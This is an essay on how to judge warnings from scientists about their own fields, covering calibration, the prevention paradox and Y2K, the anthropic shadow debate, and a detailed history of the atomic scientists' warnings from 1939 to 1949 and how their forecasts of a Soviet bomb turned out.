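# Scientists alarmed by their own fields: atomic weapons, atmospheric ignition, recombinant DNA and what they suggest about AI

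## What insider alarm is and how to judge it afterwards

When the people who build a technology fear it, how much should everyone else believe them? The question came up in 1939, when physicists began to warn governments about atomic weapons, and in 1942, when a few of them worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. It came up again in the 1970s, when biologists grew uneasy about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. It now applies to artificial intelligence, because some of the people who warn that AI could lead to human extinction work or have worked at the companies developing the most advanced systems.

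An insider here is someone, eminent or not, who does or recently did the research or development that a warning is about. An insider alarm is a warning from insiders that a technology could do serious harm. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts how Stephen Hawking made headlines in 2010 by calling it a bad idea to send messages to extraterrestrials. Hawking was a great physicist, but he did not work on such messages, so his was an outsider's alarm. An obscure programmer who worried in 1998 about date errors in the code they maintained was an insider.

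Alarm of this kind attracts notice partly because it runs against the usual pattern, in which experts worry less than the public. In *Rating the Risks*, an early study of how people perceive hazards, three groups of lay people and a small group of professional risk assessors ranked 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while the professionals put it 20th. The professionals' ratings closely followed the number of deaths per year, while lay ratings had more to do with dread and with how likely a mishap was to kill. Experts sometimes worry more than the public, however. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, points out that most radiation experts think medical X-rays and radon gas are more dangerous than the public does. The pattern may also be weaker than its fame suggests. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert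 and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The professionals in *Rating the Risks* also assessed risks for a living, which is different work from designing reactors. Designers have careers and reputations tied up in the technology, which is a reason to listen when one of them sounds an alarm, but hardly a reason to agree.

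### Calibration, and how little one event can show

Calibration is the match between how likely people say events are and how often such events happen. Suppose an engineer gives each of 100 dams a 10% chance of failing. If about ten fail, the engineer is well calibrated. If 40 fail, the engineer underestimated the risk, and if none do, the engineer overestimated it.

People are worst at judging their own accuracy when they feel surest. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and then gave odds that they were right. At odds of up to 3 to 1, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. At 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time but were right only 73% of the time. At a million to one, they were wrong on one answer in ten.

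Experts can do just as badly once they have to go beyond their data. In another test that Slovic and colleagues report, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have an even chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the chances had really been even and the engineers' errors independent, all seven would miss about once in 128 tries. Overconfidence can produce either false reassurance or needless alarm, and this test doesn't show which to expect from an insider.

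Checking calibration takes many events, because a single outcome usually reveals little about whether someone's probabilities are accurate. If a dam with a supposed 10% chance of failure stays up, the 10% may still have been right, since nine in ten such dams should stay up. Suppose one person gave a disaster a 1% chance and another gave it 50%. If the disaster happens, the evidence favours the second person by 50 to 1. If it does not, the evidence favours the first by 99 to 50, or about 2 to 1. So a disaster can count heavily against someone who called it nearly impossible, while its absence counts only slightly against someone who gave it even odds.

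Commentators often judge a probability by a single outcome. Before the 2016 American presidential election, Nate Silver's forecasting model gave Donald Trump a chance of about 30%. When Trump won, many people called the forecasts a failure. Silver, quoted by Big Think, replied that 30% had been a pretty good chance. His reply was fair, but a single win could not prove the figure right either. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, by Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, discusses how hard it is to evaluate the calibration of such forecasts and how incentives may affect how much uncertainty forecasters admit to.

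Insider alarms are much rarer than elections, so a tally of hits and misses cannot settle how well calibrated insiders are. If insiders raise three independent alarms and correctly put the chance of disaster at 10% each time, there is a 73% chance that no disaster happens. With ten such alarms, the chance is still 35%. Many insiders also never attached a number to their fears.

### Five questions to put to an alarm

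It is more informative to take each alarm apart.

1. Was the mechanism real? That is, could the harm happen at all by the route that the insiders described?
2. Was the stated likelihood reasonable on the evidence then available? People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was obvious all along, so the test has to be what the insiders could have known at the time.
3. Was the timing right? A danger that arrives forty years after the predicted date may be just as bad, but precautions designed for the earlier date may be useless by then.
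4. Was the severity right? A hazard can be perfectly real and kill ten people where the warning spoke of millions.
5. Would the proposed remedy have helped? Knowing how a reactor or a virus works gives an insider no special knowledge of how governments and rivals will behave.

An alarm can do well on some of these and badly on others, and calling it "right" or "wrong" usually hides which. A false alarm is a warning of a hazard that did not exist or was far smaller than stated. The term does not cover warnings of a real hazard that people averted, or of a real one-in-ten chance that did not come up.

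### Traps of hindsight

A warning that leads to effective precautions can look mistaken because the harm never comes. The stricter name for this is the preparedness paradox, but since the COVID-19 pandemic many people have called it the prevention paradox, the term used here. (Epidemiologists use "prevention paradox" for Geoffrey Rose's 1981 observation that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk, because so few are at high risk.) The Y2K bug shows how this effect makes warnings hard to judge afterwards. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and so could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s there were widespread predictions of serious failures, but little happened. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows noted that programmers and engineers had taken the scare very seriously, and judged that they had been wrong about how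 critical the flaw was. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem instead concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the estimated $100 billion the United States had spent on the problem had been necessary.

We cannot decide between them from the quiet alone, but a comparison with places that did little to prepare can help. Quiggin (2005) made one in *The Y2K scare*. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Italy came through fine, and so did small businesses and schools elsewhere that had made no preparations. The Senate committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that latecomers had learned from the countries that started early, and that many had turned their clocks back as a stopgap. Quiggin replies that borrowed lessons could not have helped much if vast numbers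 of devices each needed checking, as the warnings claimed.

Quiggin had been a public sceptic before 2000 and so had a stake in the matter, but the comparison is hard to dismiss. The mechanism was real and the repairs prevented some failures, but the severity was overstated, most plainly for the chips inside lifts, vehicles and other equipment. Projections made in late 1998 and early 1999 were that 2–3% of these chips would fail, and by the last quarter of 1999 testing had cut the estimate to 0.001%. Quiggin also noticed an incentive that can make any such scare hard to correct. People who urged full repairs ran little risk of blame, because they could always credit a trouble-free outcome to the repairs.

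Hazards that would leave no survivors are hard to judge from the historical record, because only planets where life has survived have anyone to look back on it. This bias is called the observer selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that it is therefore a mistake to infer from nearly four billion years of life on Earth that planet-killing cosmic events are very rare. Observers would see an unbroken record even if such events sterilised a typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes of this sort occur.

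Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that the bias exists, arguing that survival is ordinary evidence of safety even if no one could have observed the alternative. Suppose humanity has run ten experiments, all with the same chance of ending the world, either 1% or 50%. It would survive all ten about 90% of the time if the risk were 1%, but only about one time in a thousand if it were 50%, so survival strongly favours the lower risk.

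On this view, when survival records mislead, the cause is how someone picked the sample. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about whether the diet protects the heart, but one who picks ten young people at random and sees them all reach 100 learns a lot. Thomas's argument seems stronger, but the dispute matters less for judging insider alarms than one might expect. Surviving a single experiment favours the 1% figure over the 50% figure by 2 to 1 at most. The effect also applies only to alarms about human extinction, since an epidemic or a nuclear war would probably leave people to record it.

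Another problem is the choice of cases. AI Impacts looked for occasions when scientists considered whether their own research might end in catastrophe and found five: the atomic bomb and the atmosphere, recombinant DNA, a particle collider, messages to extraterrestrials, and AI. All five are memorable, and in each one somebody voiced concern. Such a list cannot show how often insiders stay calm before a disaster. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976, were absolutely certain that they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction, according to a congressional committee that Slovic and colleagues cite. The list also leaves out alarms that came to nothing and were forgotten, so it can make insiders look better or worse at judging danger than they are, depending on which cases are missing.

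### Fission, fusion and the Manhattan Project

Understanding the two oldest cases takes a little nuclear physics. Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of natural uranium, absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass is released as energy, roughly 50 million times what a carbon atom releases when it burns. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out what it meant within weeks.

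The discovery was alarming because each fission also releases two or three new neutrons. If, on average, more than one of them splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows with every round in a chain reaction. If the number doubles each time, then after about 80 rounds, which take around a millionth of a second, roughly a kilogram of uranium has split and released the energy of somewhat under 20,000 tons of TNT. If the lump of uranium is too small, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction stops. In a reactor, each fission causes exactly one more on average, so the energy comes out steadily.

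Fusion is the joining of light nuclei, such as those of hydrogen, and it can also release energy. All nuclei carry a positive charge and repel one another, so they join only if they collide very fast, which in practice requires temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. Heat, rather than neutrons, keeps the process going. If fusion heats the surrounding material faster than the material loses energy, the burning spreads; otherwise it goes out. A fission bomb is hot enough to start fusion in suitable fuel. Hydrogen bombs work this way, and the same principle led some physicists to ask in 1942 whether the nitrogen in the air might serve as fuel.

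They were working on what became the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, with British and Canadian partners. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. At the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, under the physicist Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, an artificial element that can also be used in bombs. The laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. The project tested one in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and in August the United States dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Until then, physicists on the project could share their worries with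 almost nobody except colleagues and officials.

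## The atomic scientists' warnings, 1939 to 1949

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to harness atomic energy was talking "moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, report that he limited the claim to the means "at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge, though people often cite it as a great expert's blunder. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a great deal of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine consumed far more energy than the splits released. On that evidence, Rutherford's qualified claim was right. According to another record of the speech, however, he added that people would probably never control atomic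 energy well enough for commercial use, a prediction the lithium experiment did not support.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring to escape the Nazis, read about the speech in London. By his own later account, he saw a way round the problem while crossing a street. Neutrons carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough amount of it would sustain a chain reaction. Szilard did not know of such an element, and his first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong.

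In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent, which he assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He warned the government that the idea might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. According to Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and they thought the scheme unworkable, which was true of every mechanism he had in mind at the time.

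News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939, and uranium looked like the element he had been looking for. He took his worries to Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy. Fermi responded "Nuts!" to the idea of keeping fission work secret. Szilard later recalled that another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked Fermi what he meant by calling a chain reaction a remote possibility. Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Nobody in this exchange disputed the number, but Fermi thought a cautious scientist should play down an unproved possibility, while Szilard thought the cautious course was to assume it was real and take precautions.

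### The attempt to keep fission secret

By mid-March 1939 experiments at Columbia had shown that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look just possible. German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia the same week. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to hold the results back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

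Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but under the plan the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, agreed to help, as did a group in Washington that was working on uranium. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had done much to explain the structure of the atom, also went along, though he doubted that the secret would keep or that fission could make a devastating bomb. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, credits the effort largely to foreign-born physicists. Their American-born colleagues were so unused to military work that they hardly knew what needed doing.

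The plan needed French cooperation, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. As Weart reconstructs it, Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and did not believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, least of all one promoted by a few refugees. His team also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. A mistaken press report had convinced them that an American group had already announced the main result. They also thought a bomb was many years away, which was correct for the only kind anyone was then considering, one made from tons of natural uranium.

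On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The paper prompted George Thomson to warn the British government. As Szilard had feared, it also prompted physicists in Germany to write to the education ministry and the War Office there.

American physicists censored themselves in 1940, as France was falling. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee held back the sensitive ones. By then Szilard had helped keep two important results out of print. One was Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite a good material for a reactor. The other was a prediction by Louis Turner at Princeton that a uranium reactor would produce a new element suitable for fission, later named plutonium.

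Weart suggests that publishing the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war, because German physicists wrongly decided that graphite absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, reply that the German measurement was correct for German graphite, which contained more impurities than the American kind. A published American figure could still have sent the Germans looking for purer graphite, so Weart may be right about the value of keeping it secret. But the importance of secrecy is easy to overstate. In June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that pointed the way to plutonium. German physicists read it and understood what it implied, but by early 1942 their programme had still not acted on it.

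### The Einstein letter and the German bomb

Szilard also approached governments. In the summer of 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign, because Roosevelt had heard of Einstein but not of Szilard. The letter is more cautious than its reputation suggests. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) called it almost certain that physicists could soon set up a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium, but "conceivable – though much less certain" that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. He wrote that one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft.

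Einstein offered circumstantial evidence that Germany might be building a bomb, but did not claim that it was. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and an institute in Berlin was repeating American work on uranium. He asked only for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and find money for experiments. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee, which promised funds but did very little for months.

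In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, realised that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 could work with fast neutrons and would need only a small amount of the metal. Their estimate of the amount was far too low, but the principle was right and showed that a bomb would not have to weigh tons. They added that Germany might already be developing the weapon, that no shelter would be effective against it, and that the best response would be to threaten retaliation in kind. Their argument did more than Einstein's letter to set the course of the Allied project.

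Allied scientists had decent reasons to fear that Germany was ahead. Fission was a German discovery. Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living theorists, had stayed in Germany, and the Germans were accumulating heavy water, for which nobody could think of a use except in a chain reaction, according to The New York Review of Books. Many Allied scientists thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum.

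General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out whether Germany was building an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, went through papers that German scientists had left in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. When the mission captured the remaining laboratories and scientists in 1945, it found no trace of even the preliminary stages of a weapon.

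The German army started a uranium programme in September 1939 and handed it to a civilian research council in 1942. Popp and colleagues compare its budget, about 10 million marks, with the 2 billion Germany spent on the V-2 rocket. They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944, but only with an all-out effort from about mid-1940, when Germany was winning and saw no need for one. No German physicist produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls paper, so officials never had a realistic bomb design to consider. Historians still argue about the scientists' motives. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the programme, holds that they worked as hard as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues sharply disagree, though neither side thinks Germany ever mounted an industrial effort.

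After the war, British intelligence held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) describes their reaction to the news of Hiroshima, including Heisenberg's suggestion that some American "dilettante" had bluffed the authorities about an ordinary explosive. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) cautions that only selected passages survive, mostly in English translation, and that writers have used them to support opposite accounts of what the Germans wanted. Still, their surprise is hard to explain if they had been close to building a bomb.

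The alarm of 1939 was reasonable as a warning that Germany might build a bomb. The mechanism was real, Germany had the talent and some of the ore, and Einstein did not overstate the odds. The later belief that Germany was ahead was a false alarm, and there were signs of this well before Strasbourg. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls followed the German literature in the early years of the war and found it reassuring. In March 1944 Oppenheimer noticed a German paper on uranium that suggested German research was far behind, though he warned that it could be a deception. It would not have been prudent to stop the project on this evidence, but there is little sign that anyone lowered their estimate of the odds that Germany was ahead.

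By the time the Alsos mission established that Germany had no atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project had enough momentum to continue without a German threat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed. The bomb, begun as insurance against Germany, was becoming a weapon for use against Japan. The scientists who objected in 1945 were often the ones who had pressed hardest for the bomb in 1939.

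### Bohr's case for telling the Soviet Union

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and visited Los Alamos as an adviser. He thought the bomb would probably work and that the larger problem would come afterwards. Soviet physicists were capable, the underlying science was public, and the Soviet Union would be certain to build its own bomb once it knew one was possible. If Soviet leaders learned of the weapon only when their allies used it, they would take the secrecy as a sign of hostility. Bohr therefore wanted the United States and Britain to tell them beforehand that the project existed, without explaining how to make a bomb, and to open talks about international control while the three countries were still allies.

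Winston Churchill met Bohr in May 1944, and the meeting went very badly. Roosevelt was friendlier in August. But in September, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park to keep the project secret, and called for enquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking information, especially to the Russians.

Bohr's technical argument was sound given what people knew in 1944, but his political argument, that candour would create enough trust for a control agreement, was a guess about how Stalin would respond. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so telling Stalin that it existed would have revealed very little, and might have won little trust. He could have listened politely, as he did when President Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him in July 1945, and carried on with his own bomb programme.

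### The Franck Report

Bohr had made his case in private conversations. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago made a similar case in writing to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired the group, which included Szilard. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the text. The group began *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) by disclaiming any special authority on politics. They said they were speaking up because they knew of a grave danger that the rest of the world did not.

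They gave fairly specific grounds for their claims about science and engineering. They argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years. The British already knew most of what the Americans knew, the French could catch up quickly, and Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps even if the Americans hid everything. The United States could not monopolize uranium either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and was very unlikely to have no large deposits. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level if the Americans kept working hard.

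The group also estimated what the bombs would do. A bomb with 20 kilograms of active material, of which 6% underwent fission, would equal 20,000 tons of TNT and wreck about three square miles of a city. Within ten years, bombs weighing less than a ton might each destroy more than ten square miles. The group thought science could offer no adequate defence. Some of these working estimates were too cautious. The original text placed the 20,000-ton bomb ten years in the future, but the test in New Mexico five weeks later reached about that yield. (In *The "Franck Report"*, the edited version that became famous, such bombs are possible "at present".) The group also exaggerated when it called the new weapon a million times more destructive than the "rocket bomb", which a military censor changed to a thousand. A German V-2 carried about a ton of explosive, so on the group's own figures the ratio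 was nearer 20,000.

Their political claims went further beyond their expertise. They predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb, unless nations had agreed on control. Having more bombs than the enemy, they argued, would not make the United States safe. A rival who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs smuggled into American cities in advance. Retaliation would be a weak deterrent, because it would have to come by aircraft, possibly against an enemy whose people and factories were spread out. Without an agreement, the only protection they could see was to disperse America's cities and industries, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

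Much of the argument about surprise attack depends on engineering. A country may gain by striking first if it can destroy its enemy's means of retaliation, or if the enemy cannot deliver enough bombs in reply, but not if retaliation is certain. The group had assumed that aircraft would remain the only way to retaliate, which was a natural assumption in 1945.

They therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, the proposal for which people remember them. They argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would shock the world and make it hard for America to propose a ban on the weapon it had just used. If Japan ignored an ultimatum after the demonstration, the United States might still use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. They thought control could work by rationing uranium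 ore or, with more trust between nations, by accounting for every pound of it. Either method would need effective inspection, because no country would risk its existence by relying only on another's signature.

A less familiar part of the report covers what America should do if international control looked unlikely. In that case, the report argued, America should avoid even a demonstration and keep the bomb secret, to delay the arms race and lengthen its lead. The report acknowledged that without a demonstration the project might lose public funding, that leaks might start the race anyway, and that a secret programme might deepen other countries' distrust. Its advice therefore depended heavily on the chances of agreement, but on those it offered little beyond the belief that every great power would dread nuclear war and that only mutual trust was missing.

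### The scientists who disagreed

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago project, attached a note saying that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. He added that it also overlooked that, unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would bring.

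The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Members had discussed a demonstration and worried that the bomb might fail, or that Japan might shoot down the aircraft or move prisoners of war into the target area. On 16 June the committee's scientific panel, made up of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The four also wrote that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions, and recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the work before using the bomb.

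The panel and the Franck group hardly differed on the physics. Franck's group thought that a surprise attack would ruin the chances of international control, while the panel leaned towards colleagues who believed that military use would improve international prospects. Both were predicting how governments would react to an unprecedented event, and neither group had learned much about that from running a reactor or designing a bomb.

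In May, meanwhile, Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it to Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage and had heard from Groves that Russia had no uranium. The scientists had the better argument, at least about the uranium. In July Szilard circulated a petition to the president arguing that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the United States had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. The petition collected 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, but neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima.

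The signatories were a minority of the thousands of scientists on the project. Farrington Daniels, director of the Chicago laboratory, polled 150 of its scientists in July, and his results are a better guide to opinion. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be militarily most effective, and 13% opposed using it in the war. Another 26% preferred a demonstration in America with Japanese observers present. The largest group, 46%, chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. That phrase could mean anything from a blast over open country to the destruction of a city.

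### The movement after Hiroshima

Once the bomb was public, scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere formed associations to explain it, and in late 1945 these merged into what became the Federation of American Scientists. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, describes how some of the Chicago scientists launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, with Rabinowitch as a co-founder. The *Bulletin* published a censored version of the Franck Report in May 1946.

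The scientists usually argued that the bomb could not be kept secret for long, that there was no defence against it, and that the world therefore needed international control. The first two points were technical and the third was political, but they often presented all three as if science had established them. They also set out to frighten people. The chemist Harold Urey titled a magazine article "I'm a Frightened Man". In *One World or None*, a bestselling collection of essays that the Federation sponsored in 1946, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the destruction in Hiroshima, described the same destruction street by street in New York. Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer and Szilard also contributed to the book.

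The movement won its first political fight. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department backed. The bill would have let serving officers help run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties on scientists who breached security. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it at first, but younger scientists went to Washington to lobby against it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The scientists had less success on openness. After news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress put strict secrecy rules in the same law and cut off cooperation even with Britain.

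International control was harder. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, oversaw the American plan. Oppenheimer shaped most of its technical content. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) rejected relying on inspectors to police national programmes. A country could mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful reasons and then turn them to weapons, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. Under the plan, an international agency would own the mines and dangerous plants and leave other research as free as possible. Anyone else caught mining uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their motives, and other countries would have some warning before a bomb was ready.

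That cleverly turned a political problem partly into an engineering one, but some of the engineering was shaky. Like the Franck group, Oppenheimer and his colleagues hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in isotopes that made it useless for bombs. Within weeks the government had to clarify publicly that denaturing could add to safety but could not provide it alone. The plan also required the United States to disclose information in stages, which was unpopular in Congress.

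Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls later, and they refused to give up the veto. In December the UN commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but no agreement followed.

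Some scientists blamed Baruch's changes for the failure to reach agreement. The changes did make agreement less likely, but Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and it is hard to imagine him letting foreigners own Soviet mines and factories on any terms. The scientists had a strong case that control was necessary, and many of them assumed that it must therefore be possible.

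### The hydrogen bomb dispute of 1949

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. That autumn the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether the United States should respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Teller had been working on the idea since 1942. The eight members who met at the end of October all opposed such a programme.

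No one yet had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, but the committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing one within five years. It saw no obvious upper limit on the bomb's power and thought it might do hundreds of times the damage of existing bombs, though few military targets were large enough to need it. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, said that the United States should never build it, because it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, American atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but tied their position more closely to diplomacy. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb, and argued that existing detection methods could probably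 catch anyone who broke the pledge by testing.

Teller, Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, argued for building the hydrogen bomb. They said that Soviet physicists could work out the same ideas and that Stalin would not hold back just because America did. If the Soviet Union alone had hydrogen bombs, they argued, it could intimidate the United States and its allies. Supporters also doubted the moral objection, since a country prepared to destroy cities with many atomic bombs could hardly object to doing it with one larger bomb. McMahon, who had been the scientists' ally on civilian control, now pressed Truman to build the weapon.

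By this point the worried scientists were divided. Fermi had resisted secrecy in 1939 and accepted the bombing of Japan, yet he condemned the hydrogen bomb. Teller, who had wanted secrecy in 1939, feared a Soviet monopoly and became the new weapon's chief advocate. Both sides thought that the bomb might well work and would be terrible if it did. They disagreed about whether American restraint would affect Soviet behaviour, and neither side had much evidence. Three of the five commissioners sided with the advisory committee against the programme, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his advisers for a few minutes, asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and announced that the work would go on.

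## How the atomic scientists' forecasts turned out, 1949 to 2026

The first of the atomic scientists' forecasts could be checked when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Others took decades to check, and some may never be settled because they had no date attached. The scientists were much better at predicting what physicists and engineers could build than what governments would do with it.

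### When the Soviet Union would get the bomb

The Franck group wrote in June 1945 that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The first Soviet atomic test came four years and six weeks after the American one in New Mexico. The philosopher Bertrand Russell quoted the forecast in *Has man a future?* (1961) and argued that events had shown it was the scientists, not the generals and politicians, who had insight.

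In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collected many other estimates from the period, nearly all of which were too long.

| Who | When | Time to a Soviet bomb | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck group | June 1945 | Three or four years | Right to within weeks |
| General Groves | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace | Three to six years too long |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Six years | Two years too long |
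| General Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 years too long |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | About two years too long |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | At least four years, perhaps not before 1970 | Nearly three years too long, or far more |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | One to four years too long |

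Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", though he gave no date. Six years later he admitted that his forecast had been a bad guess.

Groves was as much an insider as the physicists, and he knew more than they did. He had secretly secured control of 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought poorly of Soviet industry and engineers. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves was right about the obstacles, since the shortage of uranium and the ruined economy slowed the Soviet project most. But he failed to allow for Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to build the bomb however much its people suffered. Groves also seems to have ignored Soviet spying, though he knew more about it than the other forecasters.

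Spying makes the Franck group's success look a little lucky. The group had reasoned that Soviet scientists could repeat the American work on their own, but the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Russell thought spies had sped up the Soviet work very little, while historians often credit them with saving a year or two. If the historians are right, Szilard, Bethe and Seitz may have judged the unaided Soviet effort better than the Franck group did.

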